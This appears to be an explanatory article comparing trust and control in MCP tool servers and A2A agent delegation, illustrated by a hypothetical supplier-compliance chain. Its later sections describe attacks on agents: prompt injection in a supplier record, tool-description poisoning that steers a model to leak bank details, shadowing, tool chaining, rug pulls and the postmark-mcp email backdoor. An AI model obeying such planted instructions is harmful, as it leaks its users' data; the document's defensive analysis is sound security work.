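# Trust in tools and trust in other agents: how AI agents rely on tool servers and on opaque peers

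## What is the difference between calling a tool and delegating to another agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program offers to the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or running code. The model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs, but never runs the function itself. The application around the model, called the host, passes the request on, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. The host also runs the model, connects to outside programs and decides what passes between them. A tool server is the program at the other end of the connection, which offers functions or data with descriptions of them.

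An agent can also get help from a second agent. It then hands over a task, and the second agent works out how to do it with its own model and its own tools. The agent that delegates is the client agent, and the agent that accepts the task is the remote agent, which often belongs to another organisation. (The definition in the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* is slightly wider, since it lets an ordinary application or service act as the client too.)

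### The two protocols

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise how AI applications connect to tools. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) criticised the need for a custom connector for every new data source. With ten AI applications and fifty tools, developers would need up to 500 connectors to link every pair, but only 60 implementations of a shared standard. Anthropic also published ready-made MCP servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems at launch, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the protocol in early 2025.

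Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025, with more than 50 partner companies. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a complement to MCP, for cases where agents from different vendors have to work together. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into it in August. The first stable version, v1.0, was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

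The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, the month the Agentic AI Foundation started, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the foundation's backers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A and reports production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Huawei, for instance, uses it between its phone assistant Celia and the agents inside other companies' apps. These figures come from a promoter of A2A, and the number of supporting organisations doesn't measure how much work agents delegate across company lines. Most accounts of how the two protocols divide the work also come from Google,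 the A2A project or the foundation, all of which would like the division to be clean.

### A lookup and a handover

A manufacturer's purchasing agent, for example, has to vet suppliers before the company pays them. The agent first queries the manufacturer's supplier database through MCP. It then sends 400 supplier records, including bank details, to an outside compliance firm's agent through A2A. The compliance firm's agent does part of the work and passes the rest to a third company's sanctions-screening agent, which checks names against government lists of people and firms it is illegal to do business with. A series of agents, each passing part of a task to the next, is a delegation chain. In this chain, the compliance firm's agent is both the remote agent for the manufacturer and the client agent for the screening company.

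The arrangement is hypothetical but realistic. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes a typical deployment in which an agent queries internal databases through MCP and delegates billing, compliance review or document generation to agents run by other organisations.

The database query is a function call. The purchasing agent sends a supplier's number and gets back a name, an address, a registration number and a bank account. If it sends the same number tomorrow, it gets the same fields, with the same contents unless somebody has edited the record.

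The manufacturer gives the compliance firm a goal, such as "check these suppliers and report any that we should not pay." It doesn't specify which lists to consult, how closely two names must match to count, or which parts of the work may go to someone else. The compliance firm's agent decides all of this, and it may decide differently next time.

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* makes much the same distinction. It describes tools as having structured inputs and outputs and mostly predictable behaviour, while agents reason, plan, keep track of long exchanges and behave less predictably. In its example of a car repair shop, a mechanic agent uses MCP to read error codes from a scanner and to raise a lifting platform by two metres, and it uses A2A to talk to a parts supplier's agent. The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the mechanic asks the supplier whether a certain part number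 is in stock, which a plain stock database could answer just as well. If that exchange counts as delegation, it must be because of what can follow, such as a negotiation or an order.

Jones and Blount (2026) give a better example in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*. A restaurant's agent asks a supplier's agent to source an ingredient. When the ingredient is unavailable, the supplier's agent can suggest a substitute and continue the exchange over several turns. They conclude that the boundary "depends on the interaction rather than the code behind the endpoint" (an endpoint is the network address where a system takes requests). One system may offer a tool interface for simple requests and an agent interface for open-ended ones. This position is sensible, but it limits how much anyone can infer about trust from the protocol. If the same code can sit behind either interface, we can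 learn from a caller's choice of interface how the two sides communicated, but little about the system that answered.

### Why Google did not want agents treated as tools

From the start, Google chose to build A2A rather than present one agent to another as a tool, which would also have been possible. The first of the five design principles that Surapaneni and colleagues set out was to let agents collaborate in unstructured ways, even when they share no memory, tools or context, "without limiting an agent to a 'tool'".

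*Agents are not tools*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives the fullest argument for the distinction. A tool call either completes its action or returns an error. An agent works towards a goal iteratively and may need something from the caller before it can continue. An interface for agents therefore also needs an interrupted state from which work can resume. On this view, the tool interface is a "degenerative case" of the agent interface, one without interruption. Wrapping an agent as a tool is acceptable only if the developer does not want to support interruption.

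In the compliance job, one of the 400 suppliers might share its name with a sanctioned company and have no registration number in its record. The compliance firm's agent would have to guess or give up if it were behind a tool interface of the kind the post describes. Through A2A, it can pause the task, ask the purchasing agent for the number and continue.

Google's other reasons concern how long tasks take and how much agents decide for themselves. Surapaneni and colleagues wanted support for tasks that take hours or days when people are involved. Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, written for the protocol's first anniversary, contrasts agents with APIs, the fixed interfaces through which programs normally call one another: "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous." Its example is Foldrun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional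 structure of proteins. Given a protein sequence, Foldrun chooses among three prediction models based on the molecule and adjusts the settings based on the confidence level of its predictions.

The argument from interruption seems right as far as it concerns interfaces. The argument from duration has been weaker since November 2025, when a revision of MCP added support for asynchronous operations, in which the caller does not have to stay connected until the answer arrives. The contrast between rigid and fluid describes what developers usually put behind each kind of interface, but a developer can also put a language model behind a function with fixed inputs and outputs.

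Google gave these reasons to explain why delegation needs a richer conversation than a tool call does, but none of them is about trust. A remote agent that can stop and ask for a registration number is more useful to the manufacturer than one that can't, but the manufacturer can't learn from that question what has happened to its suppliers' bank details. If delegation also demands a different kind of trust, that needs a separate argument.

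### Identity, competence and conduct

A trust model states which parties a system's designers assume will behave properly, in what respect, and how that assumption is checked. People tend to leave out "in what respect". The question "Do we trust the compliance firm's agent?" combines several questions, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

One is identity, or whether the agent at this address belongs to the compliance firm at all. Ordinary web security helps a good deal here. A2A adds the Agent Card, a document in which an agent describes its identity, skills, address and login requirements, and v1.0 lets the publisher sign the card cryptographically. Jones and Blount say only that this lets clients verify that nobody has changed the published description, while the Agentic AI Foundation calls it cryptographic identity verification. The signature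 ties the card to whoever holds the signing key, but it doesn't show that the card is true.

Even if the compliance firm is who it claims to be, its agent may be incompetent, for example unable to tell a sanctioned company from an innocent one with a similar name. The agent's own operator writes the list of skills on its card, and Lotfi and colleagues found no mechanism in the protocol for anyone else to vouch for that list. The manufacturer could still test the agent by slipping twenty suppliers whose status it already knows into the batch and seeing how the agent classifies them. Incompetence tends to show up in the results if the client is willing to do some checking.

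Conduct is what the agent does with the data it receives. This includes whether it deletes the bank details when the job is over, whether it sends the screening company whole records or only the names that screening requires, and whether it keeps anything for use on behalf of another customer. The manufacturer cannot judge conduct from the results, because the agent could produce a flawless report on all 400 suppliers and still leave a copy of every supplier's bank details on a server the manufacturer has never heard of. The test with twenty suppliers would not reveal that copy either.

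The same questions are easy to answer for the supplier database because the manufacturer runs the server. Its own staff installed the software, can read the logs and can find out where the data went.

An agent can also behave badly when its operator is honest. Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but obeys as an instruction. For example, a supplier could type into its address field a sentence telling any AI system that reads the record to mark the supplier as cleared. The purchasing agent would read that sentence when it queries the database through MCP, and the compliance firm's agent would read it when the record arrives through A2A. Either model might follow it. Trusting an agent's conduct therefore means trusting both the intentions of whoever runs it and how the system behaves when it reads hostile text. This applies to the manufacturer's own agent too, and running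 the database in-house does not protect against what suppliers write in it.

### The claim that the two relationships need different trust

Writers on these protocols commonly describe the relation between an agent and its tools as vertical, and the relation between agents that delegate work to one another as horizontal. The terms describe rank, with tools below the agent and other agents beside it. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes A2A as "horizontal" and "peer-to-peer".

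Lotfi and colleagues argue that the critical difference between MCP and A2A lies in their trust models. They describe MCP servers as "subordinate tool providers under full host control", and A2A remote agents as opaque, autonomous peers whose internal state the protocol hides by design. Under this principle, called opaque execution, agents cooperate without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. Ghumare explains to developers that the client gets a card, a task number and the states that the task passes through. Opaque execution lets competing vendors work together and protects their intellectual property. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that it also leaves the client unable to verify what a remote agent does with delegated data, and that A2A therefore exposes its users to a broader range of attacks.

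The part of the claim about A2A is hardly controversial, since the protocol's promoters advertise opacity as a feature, but the part about MCP goes much further than the protocol's documentation. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host runs and manages one or more clients, the components that communicate with servers, and maintains security boundaries around them. It also controls the clients' permission to connect, enforces security policies and consent, and handles the user's authorisation decisions. Jones and Blount likewise write that the host controls the connection and the security boundary around it. All of this is control over whether to connect and what to send. "Full host control" suggests control over the server as well, which in terms of the earlier distinction would be control over conduct.

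With the supplier database, nobody would notice the difference, because one company runs both the host and the server. It would matter if the purchasing agent looked up suppliers on an MCP server that belonged to a credit agency. The example is therefore the most favourable case for the claim on the MCP side. The tool server is subordinate, but mainly because the manufacturer owns it, rather than because of the protocol.

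With A2A, the manufacturer's position gets worse with each step along the chain. It chose the compliance firm, its agent could read that firm's card, and its lawyers could negotiate a contract about the bank details. It did none of this with the screening company, and under opaque execution the compliance firm's agent need not even disclose that the screening company exists.

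## What can the caller see and control in each relationship?

The manufacturer can see more of its supplier database than of the compliance firm's agent, partly because it owns the database and partly because of the protocols. We can separate these causes by following one request through each protocol and noting what the caller sees at each point.

Both specifications use the same three words to show how binding each rule is. Conforming software has to follow a "MUST" rule. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and "MAY" marks an option. A caller can count on a safeguard in every conforming product only if it is a "MUST", and even then an operator may break the rule without the caller noticing.

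### One supplier lookup through MCP

The current MCP rules date from 28 July 2026, when the maintainers announced the final version on schedule after circulating a release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to the protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The biggest change in July was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client and a server began with a handshake, and the server could then recognise the client by a session ID. Now each request is independent and includes the protocol version and a list of what the client supports. The maintainers made this change mainly so that any copy of a server can answer any request, but it also affects where information a server keeps from earlier calls is visible.

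In the example, the purchasing agent's host connects to two tool servers, the supplier database and the payments system, using a separate client for each. Each client communicates only with its own server. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The database server therefore doesn't receive what the payments system returned unless the host passes it on. This isolation depends on the host. If the model copies a payment record into a database query and the host doesn't stop the call, the database server receives that record.

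The client then requests the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, a formal definition of the inputs it accepts. The lookup tool might be called `get_supplier` and take one piece of text, the supplier number. The server can add an output schema that defines the fields it will return. It can also add annotations, which are claims about how the tool behaves, such as that it reads data but never changes it. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server they already trust, so annotations can't be the reason a client trusts a server.

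The list may differ between callers with different permissions, and it may change over time. Servers that offer change notices should send one to every subscribed client. A malicious tool server could exploit these changes, because the description the model reads in June may differ from the one the manufacturer's staff approved in January.

The host puts the tool list into the model's context, and the model chooses whether to call a tool and with what inputs. The maintainers recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. They give the same status to asking for confirmation before sensitive operations and to showing the user the inputs before sending them, which guards against leaks. Making these steps mandatory would be hard, because users won't confirm 400 supplier lookups one at a time. A sensible host would probably let the user approve the lookup tool once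 and keep asking for confirmation of payments.

If the host allows the call, the client sends the tool's name and the arguments, along with the protocol version, the client's capabilities and usually the name of the application. The database server receives a supplier number, but not the user's instruction, the rest of the conversation or the reason for the lookup. Withholding this context is the caller's best control in MCP, and the schema strengthens it. The model writes the arguments and could put anything it has read into them, but a field for a ten-digit number can hold much less than one for a free-text question.

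The manufacturer can also add a check outside the host. Since July, the tool's name has had to appear in the header of a web request as well as in its body. A gateway, a program that filters a company's network traffic, can therefore read the name without opening the body. It could allow `get_supplier` and block a tool that edits bank details, even if the model calls that tool and the host permits the call.

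The caller sees almost nothing while the server works, though the server may report progress. The July revision also documents a shared convention for attaching trace identifiers, which let two organisations match their logs of the same request (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). These identifiers help only if the server's operator is willing to share its logs. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs, but a client cannot confirm through MCP that they do.

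The result goes to the host before it reaches the model. The host can shorten it, discard it or remove fields, such as the bank account when the job needs only the supplier's name. The maintainers recommend that clients validate results before the model reads them, and compare structured results with the output schema if there is one. That comparison would catch a missing registration number but not a false one. It would also miss an instruction in the address field to mark the supplier as cleared, because the instruction is valid text.

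### When the tool server needs something back

A lookup can also stall halfway, for example when two suppliers have merged and one number now matches two records. MCP's elicitation mechanism lets the server request a choice from the user. Before July, the server sent the question as a separate request, over a connection that the client had to hold open. Now the server can send a question only in reply to a call, by returning a result marked "input required" that contains the question. The host shows the question to the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

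In elicitation, the host can display a form or send the user to a web page. The client states with each request which of these modes it supports, and servers must not use any other, according to the Model Context Protocol's elicitation page (2026).

Answers that the user gives on a web page bypass the client. The proposal that added this mode to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cites passwords, payments and logins to third-party services, which the client should not see. This precaution is reasonable, especially when the client passes most of what it sees to a language model. But it also prevents the host from recording or blocking what the user types on that page, so even MCP hides part of the exchange from the host by design.

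Another MCP mechanism, sampling, lets a server use the client's model. For example, the database server could send the host its notes on a supplier and get back a summary. The Model Context Protocol (2026) guidance on sampling again recommends, but does not require, that users be able to refuse such a request, edit the prompt and review the model's answer before the server receives it.

The July revision deprecated sampling. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it. According to the proposal to the Model Context Protocol, sampling was hard to implement correctly, partly because it calls for human approval, and few clients had implemented it. The maintainers now advise server developers to connect directly to a model provider.

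This advice reduces the caller's oversight. With sampling, the host saw every prompt that the server wanted the client's model to process, and could refuse it. A server with its own account at a model provider can send the same supplier notes to that provider without the host knowing. Because adoption of sampling was low, callers probably lose little oversight in practice. Still, the change makes tool servers more like remote agents in A2A, because the caller can't observe the model they use.

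Elicitation also weakens Google's argument that agents need a different interface from tools because agents may have to stop and ask for information. An MCP server can now request information during a tool call, so the compliance firm could put its agent behind a tool interface and still ask for a missing registration number.

A tool call could also take days. In the optional Tasks extension, a server returns a handle for work in progress, which the client uses to check on the work and send further input. Neither the ability to pause nor the length of the job now distinguishes delegation from a tool call. The two protocols still aren't equivalent, because an MCP server that needs input addresses the user or the client's model through fixed types of request, while an A2A agent can write any message.

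### Permission to use the server

Authorization is optional in MCP, according to the protocol's authorization page. For servers that clients reach over the web, the maintainers recommend a scheme based on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account. When a purchasing manager first connects the agent to the supplier database, she logs in through the manufacturer's login service and agrees to certain permissions. The service then gives the client a token, a piece of data that the client attaches to every request to show that it has those permissions.

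Under this scheme, the client must name the server for which it wants the token. The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server, and it must not accept or pass on any other. The supplier database therefore must not present the manager's token to the payments system. If it did, a payments system that follows the rules would reject the token.

Clients should also request only the permissions they need for the current operation, and request more as needed. The purchasing agent would start with permission to read supplier records and would have to make a new request before editing one. The July revision added protections against mix-ups between login services. A client must not reuse credentials from one login service with another, and when a reply names the login service that sent it, the client must check that the name is correct.

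These rules are useful and stricter than the ones on human approval, but they cover only who may call the server and for what purpose, not what the server does with the request afterwards. According to the roadmap, MCP authorization also "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but the caller is now often an agent that acts for an absent user or starts further agents, which should get less authority than the agent that started them. The maintainers list this among their priorities. A2A also has the problem of passing authority safely along a chain of agents.

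Consent more broadly is up to the host. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent into their applications. A draft extension for sending files also leaves consent to the host. The maintainers' blog described the extension in the same month that Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) appeared. Under the draft, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy decides, so the protection of the manufacturer's files from the server depends entirely on the quality of that policy.

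### One compliance job through A2A

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, A2A standardises four objects: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, and an artifact is something the task produces, such as a report.

The purchasing agent starts by reading the compliance firm's Agent Card, which is usually at a standard address on the firm's website and lists the skills of the firm's agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" and defines it as a set of behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. The compliance firm might describe a skill as "sanctions screening of business partners" and state that it takes text and structured data. Unlike an MCP tool, a skill doesn't have to define its inputs field by field, so the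 manufacturer can't tell from the card which parts of a supplier record the job requires.

The schema for the database lookup contains a supplier number, so the host sends a supplier number. For the compliance job, the manufacturer has to work out what to send to an agent whose methods it doesn't know. An agent that looks only for names on government lists doesn't need the suppliers' bank details, while one that also looks for payment fraud might. The easy solution is to send whole records and let the agent use what it needs. The client has as much control over what it sends in A2A as in MCP, but it has less information for deciding what to send.

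Next, the purchasing agent logs in. The card lists the login methods the compliance firm accepts, but the purchasing agent gets its credentials outside A2A. The two companies might set them up when they sign their contract. The purchasing agent then sends its first message. One part of the message contains the instruction to check the suppliers, and another contains the 400 records.

The compliance firm's agent could answer a simple question immediately with a message. For a job of this size, it opens a task, which is first "submitted" and then "working". The client can check the task's state from time to time. If the remote agent supports it, the client can also keep a connection open for updates or give the agent an address for notifications.

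The task's state is "working" whether the compliance firm's agent is comparing names with a list, waiting in a queue, or sending 400 records to the screening company. The agent may add messages and partial results, but it decides what goes into them. It also reports the state itself, and the protocol gives the client no way to check that report against the work. At this stage, the manufacturer knows no less about what happens inside than the caller of a slow MCP tool on somebody else's server.

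When the remote agent finds the supplier with the missing registration number, it changes the task's state to "input required" and asks the purchasing agent for the number. The purchasing agent's model could look it up in the database and send it without involving anyone at the manufacturer. With MCP's elicitation, the host is meant to put the question to a user. In A2A, whether a person ever sees the question depends on how the manufacturer built its own agent. Leaving people out saves time, but it also allows a remote agent to ask for more data in the middle of a job with only a model to check whether the request is reasonable.

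A task can also enter an "auth required" state, in which the remote agent needs further permission to continue. For example, the compliance firm's agent might need permission to use the manufacturer's paid account with a company register. The purchasing agent can grant the permission, pass the request to a person, or refuse, in which case the task may fail.

A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If it completes, the purchasing agent receives an artifact, such as a report that clears 397 suppliers and advises against paying three. The client can request cancellation earlier, but the remote agent may be unable to comply, for example because the task has already finished. Even if cancellation succeeds, it only stops the work, and the compliance firm and the screening company still have the records they already received.

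### Memory between calls

A finished A2A task cannot restart, so follow-up work needs a new task. If the manufacturer has a question about the three suppliers a week later, its agent can send the question with the same context identifier, a label that groups related tasks and messages. The compliance firm's agent can use this label to retrieve the earlier exchange, so the manufacturer doesn't have to explain everything again.

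MCP now has something similar. Because it no longer has sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls can return a handle, which the model includes in later calls. In the documentation's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its number, and another tool uses that number to add an item. MCP's maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because "the model can see the handle" and carry it from one tool to another. They also suggest stating in the tool's description how long the basket lasts, such as 24 hours without activity.

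Visible handles help the caller by showing that the server is keeping something. But both handles and context identifiers are only labels for data on the other side's machines. Neither shows what that data contains, and a basket that expires after 24 hours may remain in a log for years. The MCP maintainers call the new design "stateless", but the word describes only the protocol, and a server can still record every request it gets. If the manufacturer looked up suppliers at a credit agency through MCP, the agency could list all the manufacturer's suppliers from the lookups alone.

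### What a signature on the card proves

The developer guide hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation describes how publishers sign an Agent Card and how clients check the signature. The publisher's software first puts the card into a standard form, with entries in a fixed order and uniform spacing, so that the same card always yields the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key that only the publisher holds. The signature comes with the name of the matching public key and an address where clients can fetch it. A client rebuilds the standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the card.

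A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the compliance firm holds that key, the signature is a good defence against a real attack, in which someone replaces the address on the card with their own to collect supplier records.

The client still has to know whose key signed the card. An impostor could write a card in the compliance firm's name, sign it with his own key and give the address of his own public key, and the signature would pass the check. The manufacturer needs some independent reason to connect the key with the firm, such as an exchange of keys when they signed the contract or a rule that it only accepts keys from the firm's own web domain. Publishers don't have to sign their cards, and clients are advised, but not required, to check the signatures.

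The signature verifies identity, but not competence or conduct. If the compliance firm overstates its agent's skill at telling companies apart, the signature shows only that the claim came from the firm and hasn't been altered. The firm could replace the agent's model overnight or switch to a cheaper screening company, and the old card would still pass the check. If the firm promised on the card to delete all records after thirty days, the signature would prove who made the promise, which could help the manufacturer in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't prove that the firm had deleted the records.

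### Why a remote agent may hide its work

Opaque execution has been a principle of A2A since its early versions. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

The most obvious reason to hide an agent's reasoning is to protect trade secrets. The compliance firm sells its knowledge of how closely two names must match before a company needs further review, and which lists matter in which country. If clients could read its agent's reasoning, a competitor could sign up as a client and copy the method. Worse, a sanctioned company could learn which spelling of its name the agent would miss.

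The agent may also hold information that belongs to others. For example, another customer of the compliance firm may have reported one of the 400 suppliers for forged documents. The firm can rate that supplier as high-risk without revealing who complained. If customers could look into the agent's memory, they would see one another's data, so opacity protects the manufacturer too.

Opacity also lets vendors work independently. The stated purpose of A2A Protocol v1.0 is communication between "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems", which different companies may have built with different frameworks. A protocol that exposed each agent's plan and tools would have to define what a plan and a tool look like, and every vendor would have to build its agents to that definition. Under A2A, the compliance firm can change its model or all of its software without asking its clients to change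 anything.

Opacity is mutual, so clients benefit from it too. The purchasing agent doesn't have to reveal that the manufacturer plans to drop a third of its suppliers next year, or which other compliance firms it has asked for a quote.

These are good reasons for hiding a method, but they don't apply to everything that A2A allows an agent to hide. The compliance firm could name the screening company, list the fields it passed on and give a date for deleting them without revealing any matching rules. A client with 400 sets of bank details at stake has a strong claim to know where they are, although some firms would object that their list of subcontractors is commercially sensitive too, and for a few it may be. A2A's wording, "without needing to share", lets agents stay opaque but doesn't forbid them to say more. The protocol also lets an agent declare extensions on its card, so two companies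 could agree on one that reports onward transfers, but the client can't insist on this under the protocol.

MCP has no comparable principle of opacity for servers, but a caller can't tell from a tool's schema what code runs behind it, which companies supply the server with data or who can read its logs. In both protocols, the caller can't see what happens after the other side takes over. By then, the caller of an MCP tool has usually made more of the decisions and sent less information than a caller delegating to another agent.

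### The two relationships compared

In the table, "mandatory" means a MUST in the specification, "recommended" means a SHOULD, and "optional" means a MAY or a feature that developers can leave out. Entries without a label describe how the protocol works or what it does not specify.

| | Tool server through MCP | Remote agent through A2A |
|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the steps** | The caller's model picks each call, and a person should be able to refuse it (recommended). The server decides how to carry out the call. | The client sets the goal and the remote agent picks the steps. Any human approval on the client's side depends on the client's own application. |
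| **What the other side declares** | Tool names and input schemas (mandatory); output schemas and annotations (optional). Clients treat annotations from servers they don't trust as untrusted (mandatory). | An Agent Card with identity, skills, address and login requirements (mandatory); a signature on the card (optional), which clients check (recommended). |
| **What is visible during the work** | Progress reports (optional) and requests for input, only of kinds that the client supports (mandatory). | The state of the task, as the remote agent reports it; messages, partial results and live updates (optional). |
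| **Memory between calls** | No sessions in the protocol. Servers can issue handles that the model carries from call to call (optional), and can keep records of their own in any case. | Context identifiers group related tasks. The remote agent decides what it remembers under each one (optional). |
| **Onward delegation** | The server can call other services without telling the host. It may not pass on the client's token (mandatory where the server uses MCP authorization). | The remote agent can delegate to other agents without telling the client. |
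| **Who can stop it** | The host can block a call before it leaves. Clients set time limits on calls (recommended), but a server may already have acted by then. | The client can withhold data, refuse further input or permission, and request cancellation, which may not succeed. |
| **What the caller learns afterwards** | The result, which has to fit the output schema if there is one (mandatory). Clients keep a log of their calls (recommended). | The final state, any artifacts, and as much of the task's history as the remote agent provides (optional). |

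## When does a tool server stop being subordinate?

Lotfi and colleagues base their contrast between MCP and A2A on the claim that tool servers are under "full host control". An MCP host controls the call, but its control over how the server carries out the call depends on where the server runs and what rights the server has there.

### Three ways to run the same server

Suppose the manufacturer wants a tool that looks up foreign suppliers in an official company register. A developer has written an MCP server for this, and the manufacturer can use it in three ways.

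The manufacturer can run the server on its own computer inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox might let the server read one folder and connect to the register's address, and nothing else. If the server tries to open the payroll files, the operating system blocks it, whatever the developer intended. The manufacturer then limits the execution as well as the call, so "subordinate" is a fair description. The limits can still fail. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) lists sandbox escape among the threats to MCP. In a sandbox escape, a malicious tool uses an unpatched flaw in the sandbox to run its own code on the host's machine.

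The manufacturer can also run the server on the same computer without a sandbox, which takes less work and doesn't change how MCP functions. The server then runs as an ordinary program in the purchasing manager's account, with all her rights. It can read her documents and connect to any address on the internet without the host's permission. The MCP principle that a server should not see the whole conversation covers only what the host sends, so the server may still be able to read the host's saved conversations from the disk.

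Alternatively, the developer can run the server, and the manufacturer's host can call it over the internet. A remote server receives the supplier's number and can't access the payroll files. But the manufacturer can't restrict it, read its code or find out whether the developer has replaced it.

The unconfined local server can reach far more of the manufacturer's data than the remote one, but the manufacturer's staff can read the local server's code, watch its network traffic and shut it down. It would therefore be wrong to rank these arrangements by distance, with the remote server as the least controlled. A company that worries mainly about its own files might prefer the remote server, while one that wants nobody to know which suppliers it looks up should run the server itself. The host controls the call in all three arrangements, but it controls the execution only when the server runs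 in a sandbox.

### How a description can steer the model

Control over the call has a weakness too, because the model chooses the call based partly on text the server wrote. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more secure version of MCP, defines tool poisoning as placing malicious logic or hidden instructions in a tool's metadata, such as its description.

The purchasing agent's tools might include a currency converter. Its description explains how to convert an amount, but also includes an instruction to first look up the supplier's bank account and enter it in the converter's "notes" field. A user who sees only the tool's name has no reason to be suspicious. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the supplier database and then the converter. The manufacturer has approved both tools, so the host may allow both calls, which would give the bank account details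 to whoever runs the converter.

This is prompt injection through the tool's description. The model reads all the descriptions before it picks a tool, so a poisoned one can influence a job even if the model never calls that tool. The host can't leave the descriptions out, because the model needs them to know what the tools are for. It could instead show the model descriptions written by the manufacturer's own staff, but writing them and keeping them up to date would take work.

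The example also shows how one server can affect how an agent uses another, even though MCP keeps their connections separate. Hou and colleagues list several related attacks. In cross-server shadowing, a malicious server defines a tool that overlaps with a trusted one, so that the agent calls the wrong tool. In preference manipulation, a persuasive description makes the model favour the attacker's tool over competing tools.

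An attacker may not need a malicious tool. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attack called STAC that combines tools that each seem harmless into a harmful sequence. Approving tools individually gives little protection against this, because a user who has approved "read supplier record" and "send email" has in effect approved emailing supplier records to anyone.

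Researchers define "tool poisoning" and "shadowing" differently. Anbiaee and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean giving a malicious tool a misleading name or description so that the client picks it, which is closer to what Hou and colleagues call preference manipulation. In the shadowing attack that Anbiaee and colleagues describe, the client picks the right tool, and then an attacker already in the path alters the output. The success rates that two papers report for "tool poisoning" may therefore refer to different attacks.

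### Changes after approval

A server can also behave well until people trust it and then change. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Anbiaee and colleagues count it as a threat to both MCP and A2A, because both protocols encourage agents to find partners dynamically and keep relying on them.

A change to a tool's description is easier to catch than a change to the code behind it, because the host receives the new description and can compare it with the text that the manufacturer's staff approved. MCP carries descriptions, calls and results, but not the program itself, so a converter can start keeping a copy of every amount it converts without any change to its description.

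The value of an approval then depends on where the server runs. If the manufacturer installs version 12 of a local server and keeps that version, it runs the code its staff reviewed. Many developers give up this advantage by letting the host fetch the newest version whenever it starts. The manufacturer never has this advantage with a remote server, because it can approve only the description and the operator, and the operator can replace the program at any time.

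### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, a tool server did all of this to real users. Companies use Postmark to send automated emails, such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub, a code-sharing website. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a public library of ready-made software that programmers can install.

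The security company Koi, which disclosed the attack, reported that the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the developer. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impostor with a backdoor and said it had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. ReversingLabs' software catalogue entry for the package, *postmark-mcp*, also lists malware reports from four sources, including Koi and the security company Snyk, so the facts about the code are solid.

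Users had little chance of noticing the blind copy because of when the server added it. The model wrote a recipient, a subject and a text, and the host passed them to the server, possibly after a user had looked at them and clicked "approve". The server then added the blind copy and handed the email to Postmark for delivery. The email arrived and the server reported success. A careful person in the assistant's place would have seen the same harmless inputs and the same correct result, although Koi blames AI assistants for executing everything blindly. The case fits a warning by Deng and colleagues that a compromised tool provider can cause harm even when the model's output looks harmless.

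The scale is much less certain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that makes 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi presents these figures as guesswork, and it sells a product that screens such packages. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. One developer can download a package several times, and automated systems download packages too, so the number of victims could be far below 300.

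According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Postmark writes that the attacker built trust over fifteen versions, and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but two days is hardly enough to build trust through good service. Users more likely trusted the package because of Postmark's name or the developer's 31 other packages. Koi's report followed on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the backdoor was available for about eight days before the public learned of it.

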